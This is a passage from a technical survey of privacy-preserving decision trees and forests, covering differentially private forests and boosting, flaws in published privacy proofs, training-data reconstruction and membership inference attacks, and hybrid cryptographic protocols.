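Lumberjack was more accurate than all the other private forests on every data set and at every ε. It was compared with DiffPrivLib, the smooth-sensitivity forest, another forest with random splits and, on all but the largest task, a greedy forest. DiffPrivLib and the smooth-sensitivity forest did reasonably well at small ε but hardly improved as ε rose. Both give each tree different records, which makes the leaf labels accurate even on a small budget. Their random splits then limit accuracy, and a larger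 budget cannot improve those splits.

A non-private extra-trees forest remained more accurate than Lumberjack, but Lumberjack often beat a single greedy tree trained without privacy protection, even at moderate values of ε. The results are also fairly robust to the choice of settings. Lebeda and colleagues used the same depth limit, budget split and threshold rule for Lumberjack throughout, but tuned DiffPrivLib on validation data without counting the tuning against its privacy budget, which favours DiffPrivLib.

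Lumberjack does worse at predicting numbers, such as medical charges or house prices. The average value in a small leaf is much harder to protect than its majority label, and the forest needed larger privacy budgets to come near the non-private results. Lebeda and colleagues suspect that accurate private regression may need large data sets.

### Errors in published privacy proofs

While choosing methods to compare with, Lebeda and colleagues found privacy problems in more than ten papers on private trees and forests, including every greedy forest they examined. They did not attempt a complete review or rank the errors by severity, and they believe small changes would fix some of the algorithms.

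The most common error, made by eight of the algorithms, is to check the true records and stop splitting when all those at a node have the same class, as ordinary ID3 does. Suppose 40 healthy patients reach a node, which then becomes a leaf. If a sick patient joined them, the algorithm would split the node. Anyone who sees a leaf there can be certain that the sick patient was not in the data, so no finite ε holds.

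Other papers take their candidate cut points from the data. One uses the midpoints between neighbouring values and chooses among them with the exponential mechanism. If the hospital's patients are all 35 or 65 years old, the only candidate is 50. If a patient aged 91 joins, 78 becomes a candidate too, and a tree with a cut at 78 proves that this patient is in the data. The exponential mechanism protects the choice among the candidates but not the list itself.

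Two papers train each tree on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement, but do not account correctly for repeated records. In a sample of 1,000 drawn from 1,000 patients, about 26% of the patients appear more than once. Such a patient changes a count by two or more, so noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1 is too small.

Fletcher and Islam's smooth-sensitivity forest originally used smooth sensitivity in a variant of the exponential mechanism, a combination that Chaves and colleagues later proved unsafe. Naoise Holohan found the mistake while building DiffPrivLib, which now uses a different selection method. Fletcher and Islam have added a correction to their paper.

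Lebeda and colleagues also found a mistake in one of the two earlier methods for finding heavy nodes. The method compared every count with a single noisy threshold. Its proof relied on two claims: that the shared noise keeps the privacy loss from tests on a patient's own path small, and that tests elsewhere in the tree reveal nothing about the patient. Each claim holds alone, but the tests elsewhere reveal roughly where the noisy threshold lies, which undermines the first claim. The corrected method has a much larger error.

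Among the methods in the previous section, PrivaTree is affected because it stops splitting at pure nodes. Its reported accuracy therefore comes with a weaker privacy guarantee than its stated ε. The fix looks simple, since the algorithm could keep splitting pure nodes down to its maximum depth of 4.

Friedman and Schuster's algorithm avoids the common errors. Its stopping rule never uses true counts, it draws cut points by the method that Lebeda and colleagues recommend as a fix, and it builds a single tree, so it needs no bootstrap samples. The version of private ID3 that Jagannathan and colleagues tested also uses noisy counts to check for pure nodes.

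### Why boosting is harder

The trees in a random forest are independent, so the algorithm can draw all of them before reading the data. A boosted tree depends on the ones before it, so the algorithm has to return to the same patients for every tree. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal point out that the privacy losses add up along the sequence. With a total ε of 1 and 100 trees, an equal split gives each tree 0.01. The Laplace noise in a gradient sum would then have a standard deviation of 141, larger than the sum G = 100 for A's first value in the example of boosting on secret shares.

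The algorithm also needs to limit one patient's influence on the gradients. When the task is to predict a class, the gradient g = y − p always lies between −1 and 1, and h = p(1 − p) between 0 and 0.25. When the task is to predict a number, such as a hospital bill, g is the error of the current prediction, and one enormous bill could dominate the sum. The algorithm therefore has to clip the gradients, replacing any value beyond a fixed bound with the bound. A low bound allows the algorithm to add less noise but distorts the largest errors.

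*DP-XGBoost* (2021) lists three steps of the standard XGBoost algorithm that use the data and therefore need noise: finding candidate cut points, choosing splits and computing leaf values. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2019), filter out records with large gradients, clip the leaves, choose splits with the exponential mechanism and add noise to each finished leaf value. Finished leaf values are hard to protect because a leaf might hold only one patient, who could then move its value by as much as the full gradient bound. With a bound of 1 and ε = 0.1, noise for this worst case has a standard deviation of 14.

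Maddock and colleagues (2022) instead add noise to the sums G and H before dividing them. In the first tree of the example, the leaf for A's first value has G = 100 and H = 100, which gives a value of 1. If G and H each get ε = 0.05, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 28 for G and 7 for H, and the typical error in the leaf value is about 0.3. The error is smaller in leaves with more patients.

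Maddock and colleagues also choose their splits at random. This works better in boosting than in a forest of independent trees, because later trees can make up for a poor split. In *S-BDT*, Peinemann, Kirschte and colleagues (2023) tested random splits without any noise and found that they lowered the AUC by 0.008 on the Adult data and by 0.004 on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not spam.

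*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes a different design for private boosting that keeps the model readable. Each tree splits on a single attribute, and the attributes take turns, so the model amounts to one curve per attribute. If noise puts an implausible spike in the curve for age, a doctor can edit the curve without weakening the privacy guarantee.

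### S-BDT: less noise for each tree

S-BDT starts from the design of Maddock and colleagues and reduces the noise in several ways. It trains each tree on a random sample of the records, often about a tenth of them. Because an observer does not know which patients were sampled, the privacy loss from each tree shrinks roughly in proportion to the sample size. S-BDT also divides the privacy budget unevenly between the sums G and H. Giving H a tenth of the budget instead of half cuts the noise in G by about 25% but raises the noise in H to about 2.2 times its former level, which is worthwhile when H is the more reliable of the two. Before the first tree, S-BDT publishes a noisy average of the labels so that boosting starts from a sensible prediction.

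Another component of S-BDT bases each patient's privacy loss on what they contribute to each tree. Suppose the clipping bounds are 0.5 for g and 0.25 for h. At the start of training, when p = 0.5, a sick patient has the largest possible g and h and so incurs the maximum privacy loss. Once the model gives that patient a probability of 0.9, g is 0.1 and h is 0.09. With the uneven division of the budget, the privacy loss from the next tree is then about 5% of the maximum, before counting the effect of sampling. S-BDT tracks this loss for each patient and can train extra trees on those with budget left. In the tests, this helped most when new kinds of records arrived late in training, because the algorithm could go on using the old records without weakening the overall privacy guarantee.

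The table gives the ε that each system needed to reach the same result, with δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸. The Abalone dataset covers 4,177 shellfish, whose age the model predicts.

| Data | Result | ε for S-BDT | ε for Maddock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | Error of 2.64 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Adult | AUC of 0.853 | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Spambase | AUC of 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

These budgets are far below the 1 to 10 that Friedman and Schuster used on Adult. AUC is also a fairer measure than accuracy on Adult, because a model that predicts the lower income for everyone has an AUC of only 0.5. At ε = 0.02 on Adult, the method of Maddock and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.791. Sampling raised it to 0.811 and the uneven noise to 0.825.

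However, Peinemann and colleagues tried many settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, and reported the best results. They ran this search on the same data and did not count it towards ε. They tuned the competing method in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a hospital could not reach these figures at the stated ε without knowing the right settings beforehand.

### Stopping early, inside trusted hardware

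In November 2026, some of the same researchers addressed this problem in *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026). They note that the usual private ways of choosing settings multiply ε by two or three. They fix every setting except the number of trees, which matters most. In their tests, the Adult dataset needed about 600 trees at low ε and 6,000 at high ε, while 60 were enough for Abalone even at high ε.

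MammothDP bases its stopping rule only on the noisy gradient sums that S-BDT already releases, so the rule uses no extra privacy budget. If predictions are too low on average, the gradients add up to a positive number, and each new tree raises the predictions. Training ends when the sum clearly changes sign, because the average error has then stopped shrinking in a consistent direction. To avoid stopping because of noise, the change must exceed a margin of at least three standard deviations of the noise, and the margin widens as ε grows.

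The guarantee must still cover the maximum number of trees, because on some data the rule might never stop the training. The hospital can use the leftover privacy budget for other analyses of the same records, provided that a running check halts all work on them once the total privacy loss reaches the limit. In the tests, ε includes only the budget that training used. At equal ε, early stopping clearly beat fixed settings on both regression data sets, but on the three classification data sets it helped only at low ε. It still performed somewhat worse than S-BDT with the best settings from a search whose privacy loss was not counted.

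MammothDP also addresses how far anyone has to trust the party that holds the records. It runs inside trusted hardware, a processor feature that encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it, but the operator can still time the program. Kirschte and colleagues trained S-BDT many times on three records, with and without a fourth, at ε = 0.1. From the running time alone, an observer detected the extra record 29% of the time with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. At the same false alarm rate, an observer who saw only the model could detect it at most about 0.22% of the time.

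To prevent this, MammothDP reads every record for every tree, whether or not the tree uses it, and visits every node. This made S-BDT between 1.6 and 69 times slower, but training a tree on a million records still takes only about eight seconds. The running time would still reveal the size of the data, because more records take longer to process. The data owners therefore add a random number of dummy records, about 10,000 on average, which adds 0.001 to ε.

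## Recovering training records from a finished forest

Trusted hardware hides the training from the machine's operator, but anyone who receives an ordinary forest can reconstruct the training records from it. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with four records and two trees. The table uses the same four records, with medical names for the attributes, and two trees that greedy training could grow from them. It gives the number of patients of each class in every leaf.

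| Tree | Path to the leaf | Healthy | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diabetic | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Not diabetic, smokes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Not diabetic, does not smoke | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Smokes | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Does not smoke, 50 or under | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Does not smoke, over 50, normal blood pressure | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Does not smoke, over 50, high blood pressure | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who knows that a neighbour is diabetic and was in the data can tell from the top row that the neighbour is sick. The leaf with two patients is no safer, because both are healthy.

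Together, the trees reveal more, even to someone who knows none of the patients. Tree 2 shows only one smoker, and tree 1 shows a smoker who is not diabetic, so the diabetic patient does not smoke. The only sick non-smoker in tree 2 is over 50 and has high blood pressure, which completes the diabetic patient's record. The same reasoning completes the record of one healthy patient. The two trees determine 13 of the 16 attribute values in the data.

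### Solving for the whole data set

This reasoning soon becomes unmanageable by hand, because a leaf count shows how many records meet some conditions but not which ones. Ferry and colleagues' attack, DRAFT, passes the search to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. The unknowns are every training record's attribute values and class, and the leaf it reaches in each tree. The main conditions are:

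- In every tree, the number of records of each class assigned to a leaf equals the published count.
- A record assigned to a leaf has the attribute values on the path to that leaf.

The attacker needs the splits, the class counts and the possible values of each attribute. The widely used library scikit-learn stores the splits and counts in every forest by default. For a numeric attribute, the solver finds the two neighbouring cut points that the record's value lies between, and the attacker guesses the midpoint.

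Bootstrap sampling complicates the problem because a record may count several times in one tree and not at all in another. With 100 records, a given record has about a 37% chance of being left out of a tree, about the same chance of being used once and an 18% chance of being used twice. DRAFT treats the number of uses as another unknown and looks for the data set that makes the pattern of uses most probable. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but solvers can often handle the cases that real forests produce.

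### What the attack recovered

Ferry and colleagues used three datasets, each converted to between 15 and 22 yes-or-no attributes: the Adult data, the COMPAS data (7,206 records of criminal offenders in Florida) and 29,986 records of credit card customers in Taiwan. They trained each forest on 100 randomly chosen records, with 1 to 100 trees and a maximum depth ranging from two levels to unlimited, and repeated each test five times. To score an attack, they paired each reconstructed record with a true one so that the total mismatch was as small as possible, then calculated the share of values that differed.

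Without bootstrap sampling, the error fell to zero on all three data sets once the trees were deep enough. For 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver took two to three minutes on average. With bootstrap sampling, which scikit-learn uses by default, the error levelled off at about 5% to 10%. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) reports that random guesses, paired in the same way, get 21% to 26% of the values wrong. The attack therefore removes well over half of the errors of random guessing, a more modest result than "90% recovered" suggests.

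To find out why bootstrap sampling helps protect training records, Ferry and colleagues used the true data to calculate how often each record reached each leaf, and fixed those counts before running the attack. The reconstruction error then dropped close to zero. The remaining protection comes from the attacker's uncertainty about which records each tree used.

The attack can fail on shallow trees, which contain too little information for the error to keep falling as more trees are added. Large forests with bootstrap sampling can be too hard for the solver. On the credit data, it found no consistent data set within the five-hour limit in four of five runs with 100 trees of unlimited depth. The solver also failed on some medium-depth forests without bootstrap sampling, because their counts allow many possibilities but still take a long time to satisfy.

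Without bootstrap sampling, the attack recovered 1,000 COMPAS records without error in about an hour and 1,500 in about two. The time grew roughly with the square of the number of records. Ferry and colleagues tested no more than 1,500 records, and they stopped at 750 on the Adult data and 500 on the credit data because the solver's software interface could not handle larger problems. The attack is therefore feasible against a forest built from the hospital's 1,000 patients if the data have few attributes and the forest was built without bootstrap sampling. It has not been tested on a forest built from 100,000 patients.

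Low accuracy does not protect a forest's training data. One set of forests, each trained on 25 COMPAS records, classified only 56% of new records correctly, yet the attack recovered their training data exactly. When the attacker already knew some attributes of every person, it reconstructed the other attributes with less error, but knowing some people's complete records hardly improved the reconstruction of other people's records when the forest used bootstrap sampling.

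Publishing several models trained on the same records makes those records easier to recover. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) ran DRAFT on up to 200 trees that fit the same 100 records about equally well. The reconstruction error was lower when the released trees differed more, since a tree that resembles an earlier one adds few new constraints.

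### The attack on differentially private forests

Gorgé and colleagues extended DRAFT to the forests of Jagannathan and colleagues, which have random splits and Laplace noise on the leaf counts. The attacker knows ε, and therefore how likely each amount of noise is. The solver also treats the true counts as unknowns, and searches for the data set and noise that best explain the published numbers. The table gives the error on the COMPAS data with trees of depth 5 and 100 training records. Random guessing gives an error of 21%.

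| ε for the forest | 1 tree | 5 trees | 10 trees | 20 trees | 30 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 21% | 29% | 37% | 32% |
| 1 | 19% | 15% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| 5 | 18% | 8% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| 10 | 21% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| 30 | 19% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 7% |

At ε = 5 with ten trees, each tree has a budget of 0.5, so the noise in a count has a standard deviation of 2.8, nearly as large as the average leaf count of about three. The attack still gets 93% of the values right, because every record has to fit the counts of all ten trees at once. This is consistent with the guarantee, which permits a great deal of disclosure at ε = 5.

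More trees add constraints but also divide the privacy budget further, and the attack does best with five to ten trees. When the counts are very noisy, the attack does worse than guessing because the solver fits the noise.

The 15% error at ε = 1 is harder to interpret. It is below the 21% of random guessing, and Gorgé and colleagues count any such gap as leaked training data. But their guesser does not know how common each value is. An attacker who learned from the forest only that most offenders lack a certain attribute would also beat that guesser, and differential privacy does not try to prevent anyone from learning facts about a population. A guesser who has seen similar records from other people would be a fairer comparison. At ε = 10 or more, the error is close to that of the attack on unprotected counts, so general knowledge of this kind is a much less likely explanation.

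Accuracy fell wherever the protection worked. At ε = 0.1, the forests often did no better than always predicting the majority class. Gorgé and colleagues found only a few settings that gave useful accuracy and no advantage to the attacker, typically with one tree or 20 to 30 trees. They suggest that a single tree contains too little information to attack, while in a large forest the variety of the trees makes up for the noise in prediction. However, they measured accuracy on the training records, so accuracy on new records may be lower.

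*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, concludes from this work that leaks disappear entirely only when the forest is nearly useless. This is fair for 100 records, but private forests do badly on so few people anyway. The forests of Lebeda and colleagues did well with tens of thousands of records or more. Noise of a given size distorts large counts less, while the limit on what any output can reveal about one person stays the same. It should therefore be easier to combine useful accuracy with protection on large data sets, though Gorgé and colleagues did not run their attack on any.

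Hiding the number of training records does not help much. When the attacker had to estimate that number from the noisy counts, the reconstruction error for ten trees at ε = 5 rose from 7% to 9%. Publishing only the majority label of each leaf, as DiffPrivLib does, would force the attacker to reformulate the problem with less information.

### Was this person in the data?

Membership inference has the smaller goal of deciding whether a known record was in the training data. If the data come from a clinic for one disease, a record's presence reveals the patient's diagnosis. The attack needs only the model's predictions. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, used a strong version that trains 100 substitute models on similar data, measures their confidence on a record they have not seen, and checks whether the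 real model's confidence is unusual by comparison.

The experiments covered single trees, random forests and boosted trees on six data sets, most of them medical, with about 73,600 combinations of data, algorithm and settings. Deep trees, small leaves and large numbers of trees raised the privacy risk, and the ranking of settings from safe to risky was similar on every data set. Accuracy on new records was only weakly related to the risk, so avoiding the riskiest settings usually had little effect on accuracy. On one data set of heart failure patients, avoiding them lowered the best AUC of a single tree by 0.001.

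The attack could rarely identify members with confidence. It beat chance by a statistically significant margin in only 451 of the combinations at a false alarm rate of 1%, and in 97 at 0.1%. However, four of the data sets had between 583 and 5,000 records, so these rates allowed very few false alarms and only a strong attack could pass the test. By another measure, which compares the attacker's most and least confident guesses, the attack nearly always did better than chance.

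Preen and Smith also tried checks that statistical offices apply to published tables, such as a minimum number of people per cell, which for a tree means per leaf. Models that failed the checks were almost always vulnerable, but so were some that passed. A related check flags groups whose members all share one class. Preen and Smith point out that differential privacy protects such groups poorly, because the guarantee weakens as the group grows. If a leaf holds 40 healthy patients, the ε for the whole group is 40 times the ε for one patient.

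### What a secure protocol leaves open

A perfectly secure protocol outputs the same forest as pooled training, so an attacker can run DRAFT on it with the same success. That success also depends on how much the output reveals. The ID3 protocol of 2000 reveals each leaf's label but not its counts, which a forest that averages class proportions needs. Ferry and colleagues left the adaptation of DRAFT to trees without counts for later work.

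Participants can learn more than outsiders. Suppose one hospital holds two of the four patients in the small example, the diabetic patient and the healthy patient aged 50 or under. After subtracting them from every leaf, it knows that the other hospital has a sick smoker without diabetes, and a healthy non-smoker over 50 with normal blood pressure and no diabetes. An outsider could also work out these two records, but not which hospital treated the patients.

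Systems in which the parties exchange trees or sums during training leak more. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on five systems for boosted trees in which the parties hold records on different people. The attacker is a participant who follows the rules. As in ELXGB, the sums in the first tree reveal how many records the victim has and how the classes are divided. The splits of later trees then narrow down the attribute values. On a stroke data set, the attack reconstructed at least 73% of the data in every system, and up to 96% when only the most important attributes were counted. Cryptographic summing, the usual defence, hides each party's contribution from the server but not the resulting trees from the participants. Differential privacy reduced the leak only partly and made the models much less accurate.

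### Releasing only predictions

The parties can keep the model hidden. The three-server systems store the tree as secret shares and can classify new patients without opening it, so DRAFT has no access to the splits and counts. Membership inference still works if the servers return class probabilities, and repeated queries can also rebuild the tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a 2016 study in which Tramèr and colleagues showed that outsiders could copy decision trees from commercial prediction services by using the confidence values the services returned.

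A model is easier to copy when the service explains its predictions. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, assume a service that also returns the nearest input that would have received a different prediction. Suppose the hospital's secret tree covers ages 20 to 80 and has a single cut, at 41. The attacker asks about a 50-year-old, and the service answers "sick" and gives 41 as the nearest age with another result. The attacker then asks about the ranges on either side of 41. The service finds no change of prediction within either range, so the copy is complete after three requests. The method always ends with a model that makes identical predictions, but it works only if the service will search within a range the attacker chooses.

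If the cuts divide the attribute space into K boxes, the attacker needs at most 2K − 1 requests. This maximum can grow quickly with the number of attributes. Three cuts on each of four attributes give 256 boxes and a maximum of 511 requests, but three cuts on each of ten attributes raise the maximum to about two million. Limiting the number of requests would therefore stop an attacker from copying a large forest but not a small tree.

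A copy obtained in this way lacks the leaf counts, so DRAFT cannot run on it directly. The cut points still give some information about the training records, because an ordinary tree places them between the values of actual patients. Class probabilities add more, since a prediction of exactly 100% means that all the training records in that leaf have the same class. A limit on queries does not protect the diabetic patient in tree 1, because someone who knows that this patient was in the data can learn the diagnosis from a single prediction, even if the tree is secret.

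## Randomisation combined with cryptographic protocols

A hospital and an insurer that hold different attributes of the same patients can train a tree together in two ways. They can exchange randomised copies of their records, which is quick but gives an approximate tree, or run a secure protocol, which gives the exact tree but is slow. Teng and Du (2009) combine the two methods in *A hybrid multi-group approach for privacy-preserving data mining*. Randomised records narrow the choice of split to a few attributes, and a secure protocol picks the best of those. Teng and Du first published this hybrid for decision trees in 2007.

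### Counting across two parties

The slow part is counting patients who meet conditions held by different parties. Suppose the hospital holds A, and the insurer holds B and the diagnoses. To score A, they need the number of sick patients with A's first value, which neither can count alone. Chatel and colleagues describe a protocol for this that Du and Zhan published in 2002. The hospital writes a list with a 1 for each patient who has A's first value and a 0 for everyone else, and the insurer does the same for sick patients. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the count, 300.

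To hide the lists, each party masks its own with random numbers from an outside helper before sending it, as in Adams and colleagues' later method of multiplying shared numbers. The two parties end up with shares of 300. The helper must not collude with either party. If it told the insurer which random numbers it gave the hospital, the insurer could subtract them and read A for every patient.

Each count requires sending about one masked number per patient in each direction. Patients outside a node stay on the lists as zeros, so a count deep in the tree requires as much communication as one at the root. Total communication grows with the number of candidate attributes at each node.

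### The shortlist

In the hybrid, each party adds the other's randomised records to its own true ones. The parties use this combined data to find the best k attributes at a node, and the secure protocol then compares only those k. If k = 1, the combined data determine the split without the secure protocol, and if k equals the number of attributes, the secure protocol compares them all.

In tests on ID3, Teng and Du found that the hybrid was much more accurate than randomisation alone and needed much less computation than the secure protocol alone. The hospital example shows roughly how large both gains can be. Suppose the hospital holds 20 yes-or-no attributes, including A. Two others are nearly as good, each with 280 sick and 120 healthy patients in the first group (a Gini index of 0.412, against 0.375 for A). The other 17 are unrelated to the diagnosis. The hospital randomises each attribute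 separately by randomised response, and the insurer combines the reports with the true diagnoses. The table gives the approximate chance that A is on the insurer's shortlist.

| Length of shortlist | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.6 | Secure counts at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 47% | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 74% | 2 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 87% | 3 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 95% | 5 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 20 |

At θ = 0.7, randomisation alone would choose the wrong attribute a third of the time, because the noise can easily rank either of two close rivals above A. Running three secure counts instead of 20 removes nearly all of these errors. The noise rarely ranks an irrelevant attribute above a good one, so the randomised data can be used to rule out weak attributes and the secure protocol to choose among the close ones.

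When the shortlist omits A, the loss is also usually small. One of the close rivals probably replaces it, and the tree classifies 710 patients correctly instead of 750.

### Grouping the attributes

Below the root, the randomised data become much less reliable because the insurer has to estimate how many patients meet several of the hospital's conditions at once. Teng and Du observed that randomising each attribute separately can give poor accuracy when there are many attributes, so they divide the attributes into groups and randomise one group at a time. The number of groups determines the balance between accuracy and privacy. Zhan and colleagues also used groups, but to protect records better than a single random choice for the whole record would.

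The table shows this for 1,000 patients with five yes-or-no attributes. Every combination of values is equally common, so each occurs in about 31 patients. Within each group of attributes, a patient's values are all kept with probability θ = 0.7 and all reversed otherwise.

| Grouping | Typical error on the count of 31 | True records that could lie behind a report |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attributes | 140 | 32 |
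| Groups of two and three | 19 | 4 |
| One group of five | 9 | 2 |

When the attributes are randomised separately, the error is more than four times the count, so a shortlist for a node at this depth would be close to guesswork. Grouping them makes the estimate usable but lets the insurer rule out most of the records a patient might have. Only separate randomisation satisfies local differential privacy, with a total ε of 4.2 for the five attributes.

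### What the disguised records expose

The secure protocol hides the exact counts but not the disguised records that the parties have already exchanged. These records are not anonymous, because the parties have to match them patient by patient. Suppose the insurer knows that a patient is sick and receives a report of A's first value at θ = 0.7. Two thirds of sick patients have that value, so the report raises the insurer's estimated probability that this patient has it from 67% to 82%, with or without the secure protocol.

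The hybrid also fails the simulation test of Lindell and Pinkas. An algorithm that knew only the insurer's own data and the finished tree could not produce a list that agrees with the hospital's true values 70% of the time. The shortlist also leaks information, as Chatel and colleagues note in their survey. It reveals the k best attributes at each node, whereas the finished tree reveals only the best one.

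The guarantee is therefore that of the randomisation. If the hospital sends all 20 attributes at θ = 0.7, the ε values add up to about 17, and the probability of a given report could differ by a factor of 23 million between two patients. For a total ε of 1, each attribute could have only 0.05, so each reported value would be true just 51.2% of the time. A shortlist of three would then contain A hardly more often than a random draw would. About 300,000 patients would be needed to make the shortlist as reliable as the one from 1,000 patients at θ = 0.7.

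The choice of randomisation method also matters, because Kargupta and colleagues' filter, which strips additive noise from correlated attributes, doesn't work on every kind. Chatel and colleagues describe certain schemes that substitute random values as immune to the filter, though they make the data less useful. A secure final step can recover some of that usefulness, but it doesn't strengthen the weak protection that grouping gives.

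### Random trees with encrypted leaves

Vaidya, Shafiq and colleagues (2014) considered cryptography still too slow for large data sets, and *A Random Decision Tree Framework for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* proposes another way to reduce the computation it requires. Their trees have random splits, like those in the private forests of Jagannathan and colleagues. Because the splits don't need to be scored, the parties use the data only to count the patients of each class in each leaf, and they keep those counts encrypted.

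With horizontally partitioned data, two hospitals can proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the random trees before looking at any records.
2. Each hospital sends its own patients down the trees and counts the classes in each leaf. For one leaf, the first hospital might count 180 sick patients and the second 120.
3. Each encrypts its counts with a shared public key, using homomorphic encryption. Adding the two encrypted numbers gives an encrypted 300.
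4. To classify a new patient, the hospitals find the leaf the patient reaches in each tree, add up the encrypted counts, and decrypt only the totals.

Each hospital holds only part of the private key, so neither can decrypt a count alone. Chatel and colleagues report that the protection can hold even if all but one of the parties collude. They also list the method among the few that leak no intermediate values and keep the finished model secret.

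The saving is large when the records have many attributes. For ten trees of depth 5 and two classes, each hospital encrypts 640 counts, regardless of the number of attributes. With 16 yes-or-no attributes, an ID3 tree of the same depth could need nearly 2,400 runs of Lindell and Pinkas's x ln x protocol, each with its own garbled circuit and oblivious transfers. The hospitals can also send all their encrypted counts at once, whereas ID3 must finish each level before starting the next.

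Vertically partitioned data take more work, because no party alone can tell which leaf a patient reaches. Othman and Al-Dabagh (2022), in *Privacy Preserving Data Mining Using Random Decision Tree Over Partition Data*, explain that the parties must either share basic information about their attributes or build trees whose parts stay with different parties. To count the patients at a leaf, an earlier protocol by Vaidya and others has the hospital encrypt a 1 or a 0 for each patient, depending on whether the patient meets its conditions for that leaf. The insurer then adds up the encrypted entries of the sick patients who meet its own conditions, which gives an encrypted count without outside help. This can take 32,000 encryptions for one tree of depth 5 and 1,000 patients, compared with 64 for each hospital in the horizontal case.

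Vaidya and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that random trees can be as accurate as carefully grown ones with much less computation. That evidence does not cover every data set. If only one of the 16 attributes matters, as in the earlier example, fewer than a third of the paths in a random tree of depth 5 test it. The hospitals then need many trees, and each one adds 64 encrypted counts.

Predictions also leak information about the leaf counts if the hospitals reveal the totals and not just the winning class. If two queries reach the same leaf in nine trees and different leaves in the tenth, subtracting one query's pair of totals from the other's gives the difference between the counts in those two leaves. Further queries can recover more of the counts.

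### Two meanings of randomisation

Teng and Du randomise the records, while Vaidya and colleagues randomise the structure of the trees and leave the records unchanged. Using the word "randomisation" for both has caused confusion. Othman and Al-Dabagh describe the random-tree method as a combination of randomisation and cryptography, and say it gives more security because an attacker has to discover the whole model.

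Choosing a tree's structure at random does not by itself protect anyone's record. If a random tree splits on A at the root and the hospitals publish its leaf counts, readers see the same 300 sick and 100 healthy patients that a greedy tree would show. The attack by Gorgé and colleagues also worked on forests with random splits, unless the noise on the counts was large.

If everyone learned the outcome of the random choices in randomised response, the collector could reverse every false answer and the protection would be lost. In an encrypted random forest, the hospitals already know the random splits, and encryption still protects the leaf counts. The random structure reduces the computation, and in a differentially private forest it also saves privacy budget. Othman and Al-Dabagh write that random trees can be made differentially private without losing accuracy, but the forests of Jagannathan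 and colleagues predicted poorly at ε = 0.01.

Secure protocols can also keep the random choices secret. In the random forest of Adams and colleagues, a trusted outsider gives the two parties shares of a table of ones and zeros that selects the attributes for each tree. The parties multiply the shared data by this table, so neither learns which attributes a tree may use. However, anyone who later sees the finished forest will learn which attributes it uses.

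### Later hybrids

Other designs have each party grow whole trees on its own records, which needs even less cooperation. Chatel and colleagues describe two such designs. In the first, the parties send encrypted local trees to a coordinator, who combines their predictions without decrypting them. In the second, the parties use encryption to agree on which trees to keep. The first design lost accuracy in experiments. Hospitals usually work together because each has few patients, and a tree grown on so few can be poor.

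No later work appears to have adopted Teng and Du's combination of disguised records and a secure protocol. The later hybrids in Chatel and colleagues' survey add noise to quantities computed during training instead of exchanging disguised records. *Enhanced Privacy-Preserving Decision Trees using Secure Multiparty Computation and Differential Privacy*, by Tajima, Jiang and colleagues, also takes this newer approach, which uses differential privacy to limit what the result reveals.

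Faster protocols have weakened the original motive as well. Bhardwaj, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Training Decision Trees Efficiently*, cut communication to a tenth of what an earlier protocol needed and ran nine times as fast. For N records, m attributes and a tree of depth h, their communication grows in proportion to

mN log N + hmN + hN log N

The last term, which comes from regrouping the records at each level, does not depend on the number of attributes, so a shortlist cannot reduce it. With 100,000 records, 20 attributes and depth 10, using only three attributes would cut the total to about 35%, ignoring constant factors, whereas a total proportional to m would fall to 15%. This estimate assumes that the same three attributes serve the whole tree. If the shortlist changed from node to node, the parties would have to process more attributes, and in a protocol that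 hides the tree, the shortlists would also reveal much of what the protocol keeps secret.

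## Differential privacy computed inside a secure protocol

Teng and Du's hybrid disguised the records before the secure protocol began. Later designs leave the records unaltered and add noise inside the protocol, just before it reveals a result. The protocol replaces the trusted party in central differential privacy, and the noise protects patients from whoever receives the tree.

In *Combining Differential Privacy and Secure Multiparty Computation* (2015), Pettai and Laud call these two aims computational privacy and output privacy. They cite a study that kept its data hidden throughout the computation, but the tax office, which supplied some of the data, still worried that the results would leak information.

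### What the parties lose without cryptography

Instead of using a secure protocol, the parties could add enough noise to every message to make the whole exchange differentially private. In *On the Geometry of Two-Party Differentially-Private Protocols*, Goyal, Mironov and colleagues calculated the resulting loss of accuracy in the smallest case, where each party holds one bit. Suppose a hospital knows whether a patient has the first value of attribute A, an insurer knows whether the patient is sick, and they want to find out whether the two answers match. Differential privacy requires any exchange of messages to be at most λ = e^ε times as likely under one value of a party's bit as under the other.

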